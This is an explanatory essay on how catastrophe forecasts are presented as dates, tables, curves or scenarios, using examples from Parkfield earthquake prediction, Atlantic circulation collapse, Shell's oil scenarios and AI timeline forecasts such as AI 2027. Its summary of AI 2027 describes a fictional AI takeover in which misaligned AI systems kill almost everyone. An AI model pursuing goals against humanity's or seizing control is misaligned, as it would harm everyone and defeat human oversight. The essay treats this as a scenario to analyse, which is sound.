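# Scenarios and sensitivity analysis in forecasts of catastrophe

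## Four ways to present the same uncertain forecast

Scenario analysis and sensitivity analysis are methods for planning around a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Scenario analysis means describing several ways events could go and stating the assumptions behind each. Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs or structure and recording how far the result moves. Seismologists, reactor engineers, climate scientists, epidemiologists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use such methods to estimate when a disaster might come or how probable it is. Their answers usually depend on a few quantities that nobody can yet check, such as a growth rate, a threshold or a future policy. How readers interpret the answer also depends on its form, which may be a date, a table or a curve.

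*Pictures, scenarios or probabilities* (Hulme 2004) collects several portrayals of one danger, the collapse of the ocean circulation that carries warm water into the North Atlantic. A 2003 BBC documentary showed footage of snow and ice and presented the collapse as possible within 20 years. A report for the Pentagon told a story in which the circulation shuts down within 15 years. An oceanographer who appeared in the BBC programme instead gave a probability of 50% within 100 years. These portrayals do not strictly contradict one another, since a collapse that could come within 15 years may still have only a 50% chance of coming within 100. But people who each saw only one of them would probably form different ideas of how much time was left.

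### The terms

A scenario is a consistent description of one way the future could go, given stated assumptions, with or without a probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses the word this way. Its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* describes scenarios as alternative images of the future that are "neither predictions nor forecasts". But according to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), some studies call their best guess a scenario, which leaves readers unsure whether the researchers expect it to happen.

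A projection is what a model yields if its assumptions hold, without a claim that they will. The IPCC's *Glossary* distinguishes projections from predictions on this basis. A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how probable it is. A conditional forecast falls between the two. It gives a probability or date that holds only if a named assumption does, for example "if the government imposes no restrictions, there is a 70% chance that the hospitals will run out of beds by March". The forecaster is claiming that the 70% is right under that assumption, but not that the government will impose no restrictions.

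The choice of word matters because readers know forecasts mainly from the weather. Gan (2023), in *No uncertain terms*, objected to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention calling the weekly Covid-19 death figures on its website "forecasts". Unlike tomorrow's snow, next month's deaths depend on what politicians decide today, so Gan would call the figures projections. That is fair, but calling them projections lets a modeller excuse any miss by pointing to the assumptions. The Conversation published a graph in which Paul Mainwood compared the International Energy Agency's successive projections for renewable electricity (excluding hydropower) with its actual growth. The projections were too low eleven times in a row. After enough such misses, it is reasonable to ask why anyone still uses those assumptions, even if the figures are called projections.

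The remaining terms describe how probability is spread over dates. The mode is the single most probable date, and the median is the date by which the probability reaches 50%. The two usually differ for arrival times because a danger can come much later than expected but cannot come before today. A cumulative curve shows the probability that the event will have happened by each date. It rises from zero and crosses 50% at the median. A mixture is a weighted average of several distributions.

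Mode and median are easy to confuse, and newspapers have done so. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI overtakes people in 2027. That year was close to the group's mode. When the group's estimates later moved back, several newspapers measured the change from the old mode to a new median. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* allows a comparison of medians. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats top experts at virtually every task had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, so measuring from 2027 adds about a year to the delay.

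### A danger that arrives after N doublings

Suppose that a danger arrives once some quantity has doubled N times, and that each doubling takes D years. The quantity might be the number of infected people, or the concentration of a pollutant. The danger then arrives after N × D years. Nobody is sure of either input: N could be 6, 10 or 14, and D could be half a year, one year or two. The arrival times, in years, are these:

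| | N = 6 | N = 10 | N = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| D = 1 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| D = 2 | 12 | 20 | 28 |

The shortest way to publish this forecast is to take the middle value of each input and announce the product, ten years. People can remember a date, plan around it and check it afterwards. But they can't see that another forecaster, using the same model with other defensible inputs, would have announced three years or 28. They also can't tell whether "ten years" is a mode, a median or just the result of using the middle inputs. Announcing "ten years and two months" would add false precision, a result more exact than the evidence and assumptions allow. People who defend the single date, or the single dated story, argue that a concrete claim gives others something definite to dispute and build on. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, makes that case in *50* (2026), an episode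 of the interview podcast AXRP.

Printing the whole table restores the spread and shows where it comes from. The date runs from 5 to 20 years down the middle column, where the doubling time varies, but only from 6 to 14 along the middle row, where the threshold varies. Six doublings are 64-fold growth and fourteen are more than 16,000-fold, so being wrong about the threshold by a factor of 256 can change the date less than being wrong about the doubling time by a factor of four.

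The table doesn't show, though, how likely each cell is. Four of the nine dates fall within seven years, but that share depends on which values the forecaster chose to print, so it isn't a 44% probability. Adding a row for D = 3 would lower the share to four in twelve without any new evidence. Researchers do count scenarios this way. In work on the Greenland ice sheet by Gregory and colleagues, which Hulme describes, 34 of 35 scenarios crossed the temperature at which the ice sheet would probably disappear over a few centuries. When the trigger was summer temperature instead of annual temperature, 24 did. Hulme reports these as probabilities of 97% and 69%, which is correct only if every scenario is equally likely.

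Defenders of scenarios without probabilities reply that sometimes nobody can honestly assign probabilities. The IPCC's emissions report contained 40 scenarios from six computer models. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) recounts the report's position that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them.

Real forecasts can have almost exactly this form. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates when an AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. The estimate uses the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, which Kokotajlo puts at 2 today and at 20 when the milestone arrives. The quantity that doubles is this factor minus one, so it has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months from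 August 2026, or May 2028. The same post derives a doubling time of about three and a half months from surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic, which gives November 2027 instead. Forecasters do revise such inputs. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), which used a different measure of progress, had already brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the threshold.

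### From dates to curves

Neither the date nor the table leaves room for luck. Growth is uneven, and even someone who knew N and D would miss by something. To allow for that, fix N at 10 and let the arrival time follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve in the logarithm of time. The three values of D give medians of 5, 10 and 20 years. The width of each curve, its log-spread, is 0.5, which puts roughly two-thirds of the probability within a factor of 1.65 of the median (for the middle curve, between about 6 and 16.5 years). The probability that the danger has arrived by year t is then

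P(t) = Φ( ln(t/m) / 0.5 )

where m is the median and Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. For m = 10 and t = 5, the expression in brackets is −1.39, and Φ of that is 8%. The other values follow in the same way:

| | Median (years) | By year 5 | By year 10 | By year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0.5 | 5 | 50% | 92% | 99.7% |
| D = 1 | 10 | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| D = 2 | 20 | 0.3% | 8% | 50% |
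| Equal mixture of the three | 10 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

A forecaster can draw the first three rows as three cumulative curves on the same axes. The graph makes it easy to see how much the forecast depends on the doubling time, since the chance of arrival by year 5 ranges from negligible to even. It doesn't show which curve to believe. It also leaves out the uncertainty about N, because a full set would need nine curves and would be hard to read. This form suits people who think the useful thing to learn from a forecast is which assumption changes the answer. Some of them calculate what share of the variance each input accounts for. Lempert and colleagues describe a version for policy, in which the analyst works out how probable severe climate damage would have to be before a favoured strategy stopped being the best one.

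Overlaid curves can also show where forecasters differ, with one curve per person instead of one per parameter value. In their August 2026 post, Lifland and colleagues each drew a curve for the programming milestone. Their medians are November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). They nearly agree on the early end, with a 10% chance by January or June 2027, but the dates by which each is 90% sure are decades apart, at April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. The forecasts are all conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible.

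The last row of the table shows the merged curve. It gives one probability for each date, which an insurer or a finance ministry can use in a calculation. By year 5 it reaches 20%, compared with 8% for the central curve. The merged curve is higher because the central curve could be too low by much more than it could be too high. It is 42 points too low if the doubling time is half a year, but at most 8 points too high if the doubling time is two years, because a probability can't be below zero. Averaging the inputs before calculating the probability would miss this asymmetry.

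Reporting only the median would also hide the difference between the two curves, since both cross 50% at year 10. The mode is about 7.8 years for the central curve and a little under 5 for the merged one. The central curve puts 80% of its probability between about 5 and 19 years, while the merged curve spreads the same share between about 4 and 27.

Merging the three curves into a single line hides their disagreement. At year 5 they give 50%, 8% and 0.3%, and about 85% of the merged 20% comes from the curve with the half-year doubling time. Three experts who each said 20% would produce the same merged figure. The equal weights are a further assumption, and rival models seldom come with an obvious set of weights. Still, people who want probabilities think that a decision needs them in any case. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that the fight against global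 warming has to begin with an estimate of how likely it is. Lempert and colleagues, who have doubts about this approach, report its advocates' main argument that politicians will make up their own probabilities where experts decline to give them.

### Why catastrophes make the choice harder

For ordinary events, experience would eventually show which form serves people best and whose forecasts are accurate. A weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain on several hundred days soon finds out whether it rains on about a fifth of them. Catastrophes offer few past cases or none, and the IPCC's definition of a "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcome even includes events whose probability is not well known. In the doubling example, a single observation after five years would do little to show whether the central curve or the merged one was right. If the danger had arrived by then, that would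 favour the merged curve by a factor of about 2.4. If it had not, that would favour the central curve by a factor of about 1.14.

Checking the inputs is more useful. After two years the quantity will have grown about 16-fold if D is half a year, fourfold if D is one year and twofold if D is two, so measuring it then will show roughly which row of the table applies. N can't be checked early, because nobody can observe a threshold before the quantity reaches it. Lifland and colleagues had this problem with their older method, which extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete. They concede that it is unclear what length would correspond to their milestone, or whether any finite length would.

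Acting too late also causes losses, so the way a forecast is presented can change what a minister does. Suppose a protective measure costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, and works if the danger arrives within five years. Going by expected loss alone, it is worth buying when the probability of arrival by year 5 exceeds 10%. A minister who has been told "ten years" sees no hurry. One who has the central curve finds a probability of 8% and waits, while one who has the merged curve finds 20% and buys. With the overlaid curves, the minister can work out how much credence the half-year doubling time would need to justify buying. The answer is about 4% if all the rest goes to the one-year doubling time. I would find it hard to argue that an assumption deserves less than that when a competent forecaster has chosen to publish it.

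Forecasts of catastrophe can also change what people do. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI system that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they call for such a slowdown in the same post. If the companies pause and no such system arrives in 2027, the forecast will not have failed, because its condition did not hold, but nobody will have learned whether it was right. Similarly, in the doubling example, a policy that stretches the doubling time from one year to two moves the central date from year 10 to year 20. In year 12, people who remember only "ten years" will call the forecast a false alarm, even though the table gave year 20 for a two-year doubling time.

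## Naming one date or telling one story

A forecaster who publishes a single date, or a single story with dates in it, knows that events will probably not follow it. The arguments for publishing one anyway are that a date is easy to remember and check, and that writing a story exposes gaps in the authors' thinking. *AI 2027* is a good test of these arguments because its authors have explained their choices, graded their own predictions and publicly corrected newspaper reports.

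### What a concrete story is good for

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain from mid-2025. Its AI systems come close to automating all coding early in 2027, then speed up their own development and far surpass people at every intellectual task within about a year. In one of the story's two endings, the company races on, and AI systems whose goals differ from ours kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, a short slowdown gives the developers just enough time to bring the systems under control.

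Writing at this level of detail forces decisions that an abstract argument can skip. Lifland told AXRP that the group spent a while trying to write a happy ending in which making AI safe takes longer than two or three months, but struggled to make it realistic because they could not find plausible international politics that allowed so long a slowdown. They would be unlikely to have discovered this by assigning a probability to "a good outcome". They also had to decide exactly what goals the AI systems have, and chose an answer that, as Lifland remembers it, they thought had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

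Such details make the whole story improbable. Ten independent details that are each 80% likely have only an 11% chance of all being right. Lifland accepts this as a consequence of being specific.

The second advantage is that readers can grade a dated story. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier one, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that it got many things wrong, but credit it with foreseeing sweeping controls on AI chip exports, training runs that cost $100 million, and models that reason in writing before they answer. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that a reader could mistake the 2021 story for a slightly garbled history of the following four years. Alexander is a co-author of *AI 2027*, so his verdict is not independent. But anyone can check it by rereading the 2021 post, which would be impossible if Kokotajlo had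 written only that AI would soon matter a great deal.

People also finish stories and pass them on. Lifland said a scenario feels more urgent than an argument, and according to Axios' *First look* (2026), US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. Whether that is an advantage depends on what readers remember.

### Why the authors chose 2027

When the group began writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median year for AI at least as good as the top experts at virtually every intellectual task was 2027. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Changing the year in the story would have meant rewriting a nearly finished draft, so the group kept 2027. The other authors were content with this because they thought 2027 was plausible and close to the most likely year.

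Lifland has since defended the choice with a rule of thumb that a mode is an acceptable date for a story if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecaster's distribution and the forecaster is open about using it. For lognormal curves like those in the doubling example, the mode lies at the percentile Φ(−s), where s is the log-spread. With the log-spread of 0.5 used there, the mode is at the 31st percentile, well within Lifland's range. Once the log-spread exceeds about 1.04, the mode falls below the 15th percentile and fails the rule. At that threshold, a distribution with a median of ten years has a mode of 3.4 years.

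The rule permits using the mode when a forecaster is fairly confident and rules it out when they are very uncertain, which seems right. It would also have ruled out the mode for some of the group's later curves, if they were lognormal. For example, Lifland's August 2026 curve for automated coding has a log-spread of about 2 in its late half, from the median to the 90% date.

Critics of the choice would have preferred 2029 or 2030. They argue that if 2027 passes quietly, the public will conclude that these people are always wrong and stop listening. Defenders reply that people should hear about a serious danger that could come soon, even if it will more likely come later. The defenders are right that an early date can matter more than the median, since the minister in the doubling example had good reason to act on a 20% chance. But the minister needed to know that the chance was 20%, and a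 story set in 2027 doesn't give a probability.

Stories also leave out surprises. Lifland gives the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always writes down the most likely next step will never include it, even though it has a 60% chance of happening at least once in 30 months. He thinks the group probably should have included more such events, but recognises that critics would have attacked each one as far-fetched.

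### Grading the story

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the story's first months with what had happened. They estimated how fast each quantity had grown relative to the story, and put overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

That figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives 58% to 66% when each category of prediction counts equally. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, and the authors did not want these to dominate. They also graded the scenario's prose. They had correctly predicted that AI agents sold as personal assistants would struggle to find users while coding agents took off, but had overestimated the leading company's lead over its rivals at three to nine months, which they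 now put at zero to two months.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. It also recorded some clear misses. In the story, China merges its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, but this had apparently not happened. The worst numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, as measured by a survey.

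Stretching the story's timeline to match the grade gives a new forecast. At 75% of the story's speed, AI would automate coding in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his own August forecast one month earlier partly for this reason. Progress could not have been measured this way against a vaguer forecast.

A grade given in 2026, however, covers only what people can measure before AI takes over its own development. In the doubling example, this is like measuring the doubling time and learning nothing about the threshold. The claims that make the story frightening, that automated research leads to an explosion and that the resulting systems turn on people, remain ungraded. Individual grades also change quickly. The graders had put company valuations at 44% of the predicted speed, but one of them noted in an exchange that Second Thoughts published that valuations were about on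 trend a few months later.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts the measurements. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show much shorter tasks. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could do inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* implies. If he is right, the 65% and 75% grades are too high for the ability that matters most. He can make such a precise objection only because *AI 2027* gives numbers.

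### What the newspapers did with the year

A date can mislead people if the forecaster puts too narrow an interval around it, if other people drop the interval when they repeat the date, or if the interval holds only when some unmentioned model is right. The main problem with *AI 2027* was that people repeated its date without the interval.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its computer model. The new one, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. The Irish Examiner, in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that the group now expected autonomous coding by AI in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034.

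The AI Futures Project published a correction in January 2026, objecting that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were confident of 2027. The Guardian, the Daily Mirror, the Independent and the Washington Post had also compared the old mode with the new model's "date with median parameters", the date the model gives when every input is set to its median. Those inputs were Lifland's, which the group's website displayed by default, but the articles presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. The apparent delay therefore combined changes in the model, the statistic and the person whose estimates were used.

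A small example shows how far the statistics can differ even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose that a danger arrives after four independent steps. Each step most probably takes one year, but it can drag on, so that its median is 1.7 years and its average is two (a gamma distribution with shape 2). The same beliefs then give four different dates:

| Way of choosing the date | Years from now |
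|---|---|
| Add up the most probable duration of each step | 4.0 |
| Add up the median duration of each step ("median parameters") | 6.7 |
| Mode of the total | 7.0 |
| Median of the total | 7.7 |

A story in which each of the four steps takes its most probable time puts the danger at year 4, but the chance that it comes that early is only 5%. One step may well go that quickly, but all four rarely do. Setting each parameter to its median also gives an earlier date than the true median, because long delays add more to the total than quick steps take away. In a more complicated model, the difference can go the other way. A newspaper that compared 4.0 from one article with 7.7 from the next would report a delay of nearly four years, even though the forecast had not changed.

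The authors accept part of the blame, since they had not reported their old medians or their new mode prominently. The note on the scenario's page that calls 2027 the modal year dates from 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, but the year had been in the title from the start. Most readers who repeated "2027" were repeating what they had seen, and no later note would have reached all of them. Printing the median and a range next to the year wherever it appeared would have helped.

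A fair comparison follows one person and one statistic, so the table gives each author's median date for the arrival of AI that matches or beats top experts at virtually every intellectual task. The figures up to January 2026 come from the correction. The April figures apply the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that month.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
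| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland's median moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and publication, far more than the four-year delay that followed. Both medians then began moving earlier again within months of the articles about a retreat, and the August update moved them slightly earlier still.

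In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much further. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly thanks to AI. From this Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story on that measure. Mainly because of METR's report, they all now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Their probabilities that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, again assuming no deliberate slowdown.

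Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of their model-based ones, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Either something quite unlikely had happened, or the distribution was too narrow, or METR's estimate is too high. METR would not be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. Outsiders can't do much to settle the question. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

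In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of an AI researcher of this kind in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also asks why forecasters needed METR to tell them what the companies were already claiming about their own speed. The question is a good one, because a median that moves by years after one report probably rested on too little evidence. Readers who took only "2027" from the original story are now closer to the forecasters' view than readers who took "delayed" from the January headlines, but neither group learned how unsettled that view was.

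### Parkfield: an interval that was too narrow

Seismologists at Parkfield, a hamlet on the San Andreas Fault in central California, published both a date and a time window for the next earthquake. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (1985), William Bakun and Allan Lindh used these six dates to predict the seventh earthquake.

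The gaps between the earthquakes were about 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. They average 21.9 years, and adding that to 1966 gives 1988. The 12-year and 32-year gaps add up to 44 years, about twice the average, so Bakun and Lindh treated the 1934 earthquake as one that came about ten years early, and the 1966 earthquake as a return to the schedule. They explained that stress on the fault builds at a steady rate and the fault normally breaks when the stress reaches a fixed level, but that something can occasionally set it off sooner.

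They calculated the window by numbering the earthquakes from one to six, leaving out the fifth, and fitting a straight line through the other five dates. The line puts the seventh earthquake at 1988.0, with a 95% interval of 5.2 years either side. The US Geological Survey endorsed the prediction in 1985 and, with the state of California, installed instruments around the fault. The window closed at the start of 1993 without the predicted earthquake. A magnitude 6.0 earthquake came on 28 September 2004, nearly 17 years after the central date.

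The public heard both "1988" and "before 1993", but the interval was wrong. With the 1934 earthquake excluded, the remaining dates all lie within about a year and a half of the fitted line, so the earthquakes appear to come at regular intervals. With 1934 included as the fifth earthquake, the same method gives 1983, plus or minus about 17 years. That interval is more than three times as wide, but it would still have ended before the earthquake came.

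A simpler calculation drops the schedule and treats the five gaps as independent draws from one bell curve. The range that should contain the next gap 95% of the time is then about zero to 44 years, which puts the next earthquake between 1966 and 2010. This range includes 2004, but it was too wide for officials to plan around. Getting a useful window from six earthquakes required an assumption about 1934, and that assumption came from looking at the same six earthquakes.

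In a related objection, James Savage (1993) argued in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* that the forecasters had not sufficiently considered other explanations of the sequence. The simplest is that earthquakes occur at random at the same average rate. In that case, the chance of one between April 1985 and the end of 1992 was about 30%, compared with roughly 95% under the regular schedule.

The miss was therefore very informative. A quiet window was about 70% likely if earthquakes come at random and about 5% likely if the schedule was right, so it favours the random model by a factor of 14. In the doubling example, five uneventful years favoured one curve over the other by a factor of only 1.14. People who want forecasters to commit themselves can fairly cite Parkfield, because seismologists would have learned much less from the failure of a vaguer prediction.

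Later measurements also weakened the physical explanation. In *Testing time-predictable earthquake recurrence by direct measurement of strain accumulation and release* (2002), Jessica Murray and Paul Segall used surveys of ground movement to work out when the fault had regained the stress it released in 1966. If an earthquake comes as soon as a fault has regained that stress, the next one should have struck by 1987.

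After the earthquake, David Jackson and Yan Kagan (2006) judged the 1985 prediction unsuccessful in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*. Bakun himself and his colleagues reported in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (2005) that the instruments had picked up no obvious warning signs. They concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still not possible, and recommended work on forecasting where and how strongly the ground will shake. They could say this with some authority because the earthquake had broken the fault in the middle of a dense network of instruments, which had been installed because of the 1985 prediction.

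### The Atlantic circulation: a range that depends on a model

Twenty years after the BBC's documentary about a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen published *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023). They used statistical methods to estimate that the circulation would collapse around the middle of the century if greenhouse gas emissions continued on their current course.

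Scientists have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, which is too short a record for the purpose. The Ditlevsens instead used sea surface temperatures in the northern North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020. The circulation carries heat there, so a weaker circulation should leave the region cooler than it would otherwise be. To remove the effect of global warming, they subtracted twice the change in the global average sea surface temperature.

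They then looked for signs that the system was losing stability. A stable system returns quickly to its resting state after a disturbance. As it nears a tipping point it returns more slowly, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. The Ditlevsens found both changes in the temperature record. To turn these signs into a date they needed an equation for how the system approaches the tipping point, and they used the standard one:

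dX = −[A(X − m)² + λ] dt + σ dB

Here X is the temperature index that stands for the strength of the circulation, A and m are constants, and σ dB is random noise. While λ is negative, X has a stable resting point. X returns to it at a rate of 2√(A|λ|), which falls as λ rises towards zero. At zero the resting point disappears and the circulation collapses. The Ditlevsens assumed that λ stayed constant until 1924 and has risen linearly towards zero since. The best-fitting line reaches zero in 2057, with a 95% confidence interval of 2025 to 2095.

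The Guardian's headline was that the Gulf Stream could collapse as early as 2025. This gave only the early end of the interval and confused the Gulf Stream with the larger circulation it belongs to. The full interval would also have misled readers, because it shows only how much random noise could shift the estimated date. The Ditlevsens obtained it by simulating their fitted equation many times and estimating the date afresh from each simulation. Every simulated ocean follows that equation and approaches a tipping point at a constant rate. The interval therefore doesn't account for the possibility that the equation is wrong or that the temperatures are a poor substitute for the circulation.

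Small errors in these assumptions could greatly change the date. On the best-fitting line, λ had covered 72% of the distance to zero by 2020. If it had covered half as much, a straight line from the same starting point would reach zero in 2190.

In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) tested how much such choices matter by applying the method to different temperature datasets and different ways of representing the circulation. The estimated dates ran from 2050 to 8065. One problem is that far fewer ships took measurements in the 19th century, and the compilers of each dataset filled the gaps differently. Changes in coverage can alter the size and persistence of the fluctuations, which the method uses to detect a loss of stability. Ben-Yami and colleagues also object that nobody knows whether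 past changes will continue in a straight line. They conclude that the historical record can't reliably date a tipping point, even if one is approaching.

The Ditlevsens' paper had acknowledged some of these limits, including the possibility that the circulation would collapse only partly. In their defence, evidence that the circulation is losing stability requires fewer assumptions than a date does, and it could justify a warning even if the date is worthless. Niklas Boers, who worked on the 2024 critique, had reported such evidence in *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2021). The disagreement is mainly about whether that evidence can be used to predict the year of a collapse. The critics have the better case on that question, because the method's estimate varies by 6,000 years depending on the data used. The circulation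 isn't shown to be safe, however, since the estimates include 2050.

Later studies have not settled the timing. In the preprint *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse*, Emma Smolders, René van Westen and Henk Dijkstra (2024) used a climate model in which the circulation collapses to find where in the ocean the warning signs should be clearest. They then looked for these signs in reconstructions of the real Atlantic and estimated a collapse between 2037 and 2064, with a 59% chance before 2050. By contrast, in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Jonathan Baker and colleagues (2025) examined 34 climate models and found that the circulation weakened under extreme conditions but did not stop entirely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water up to the surface.

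In *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse in CMIP6 projections*, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) followed model runs past 2100, the usual end date. The northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of the runs with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. These are shares of the available runs, so the caution about the Greenland counts applies too. The Ditlevsens also dated a different event, the moment when collapse becomes unavoidable, and the shutdown itself could follow decades later.

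Comparing only the ranges, 2025–2095 and 2037–2064, can exaggerate how much scientists narrowed the date in the year between the two estimates. The later range is narrower partly because it covers 80% of the probability instead of 95%. The later estimate also relies on a particular climate model to choose which signs to look for, and its range doesn't include the chance that the real ocean behaves like the models in which no collapse occurs.

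## Several scenarios without probabilities

A forecaster may reasonably decline to name a date when it depends as heavily on the choice of data as the date for the Atlantic circulation does. Scenario planners instead describe several futures without saying how likely each one is. They want to know whether a plan would work in all of them or only in the one its makers had in mind.

### From nuclear war to the price of oil

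The practice began after the Second World War at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. Herman Kahn, a strategist there, wrote imaginary sequences of events leading to nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, likens them to plot summaries of plays or films. Kahn used them to convince the Air Force that a crisis could end in many ways, some much better than others. He didn't need probabilities, since he wasn't claiming that any of these wars would happen.

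*The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn founded in the 1960s, recommends making scenarios plausible without limiting them to the most probable events. Most observers would have found much of history implausible beforehand, and some of it still looks implausible afterwards. According to Mitchell's *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist*, the method was so complicated that it nearly died out in the armed forces before the 1970s. Its best-known success came at the oil company Shell.

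Pierre Wack and his colleague Ted Newland developed Shell's version (Harvard Business Review, 2013). Shell had previously planned from forecasts. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) conceded that these had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but he thought their usual accuracy made them more dangerous. According to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer*, he thought so because forecasts sooner or later miss a major shift, which is when managers most need a warning.

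Shell's planners sent senior executives their first oil-price scenarios by mid-1971. Wack thought these early attempts did little more than put numbers on uncertainties that managers already knew about. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) calls such scenarios "first-generation". For example, oil might cost $20 a barrel in one scenario and $40 in another. It would be more useful for an executive to know who might raise the price, and why.

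In 1972, Wack's team presented scenarios that explained how each outcome could come about. In one group, the supply of oil broke down around 1975. Demand was growing quickly, and some Gulf states were earning more than they could usefully spend, so they would do better to leave oil in the ground than to pump it and let inflation erode the proceeds. In the other group, supply kept up with demand, as most managers assumed it would. In one version, which the team called the three-miracle scenario, this would happen only if the industry found enormous new reserves, the producing countries pumped as much as their customers wanted, and no war or accident interrupted supplies, since nobody would have spare capacity to replace them.

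In October 1973 Arab producers cut their output during a war with Israel, and by January 1974 the official price of Gulf oil had risen from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12. Shell's managers had already heard why such a shock might happen, although the team had expected it about two years later. Wack had given them no percentages, but he had described one future as three miracles, which implied that he thought it less likely than the alternative.

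### How planners build a set of scenarios

Planners start from a decision. Suppose a town takes its drinking water from a lake where toxic algae are spreading, and the water becomes unsafe once the algae have doubled ten times. The council has to decide whether to build a filtration plant that would last five years.

The planners first list the forces that affect the algae, such as farming, rainfall and regulation. Fertiliser already in the soil will wash into the lake whatever farmers do next, so it belongs in every scenario. Wack called such settled developments "predetermined elements". His example was the flood that is certain to reach cities downstream within days of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges.

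The planners then pick out the critical uncertainties, the forces that matter most and that nobody can predict. In this case they are whether farming expands and whether farmers accept limits on fertiliser. Two uncertainties with two values each give four combinations. If farming shrinks, the limits hardly matter, so the planners can merge two of the four. They write a storyline for each remaining combination, explaining how the present could turn into that future, and set the results side by side. The costs in the last three rows are percentages of the loss the town would suffer from unsafe water.

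| | Boom | Managed growth | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming upstream | expands | expands | shrinks |
| Limits on fertiliser | farmers defeat them | farmers accept them | hardly matter |
| Town's tax revenue | rises | rises slowly | falls |
| Algae double every | 6 months | year | 2 years |
| Water becomes unsafe in | year 5 | year 10 | year 20 |
| Cost of building now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of checking in year 2 and building late if necessary | 15 | 0 | 0 |
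| Cost of doing nothing for five years | 100 | 0 | 0 |

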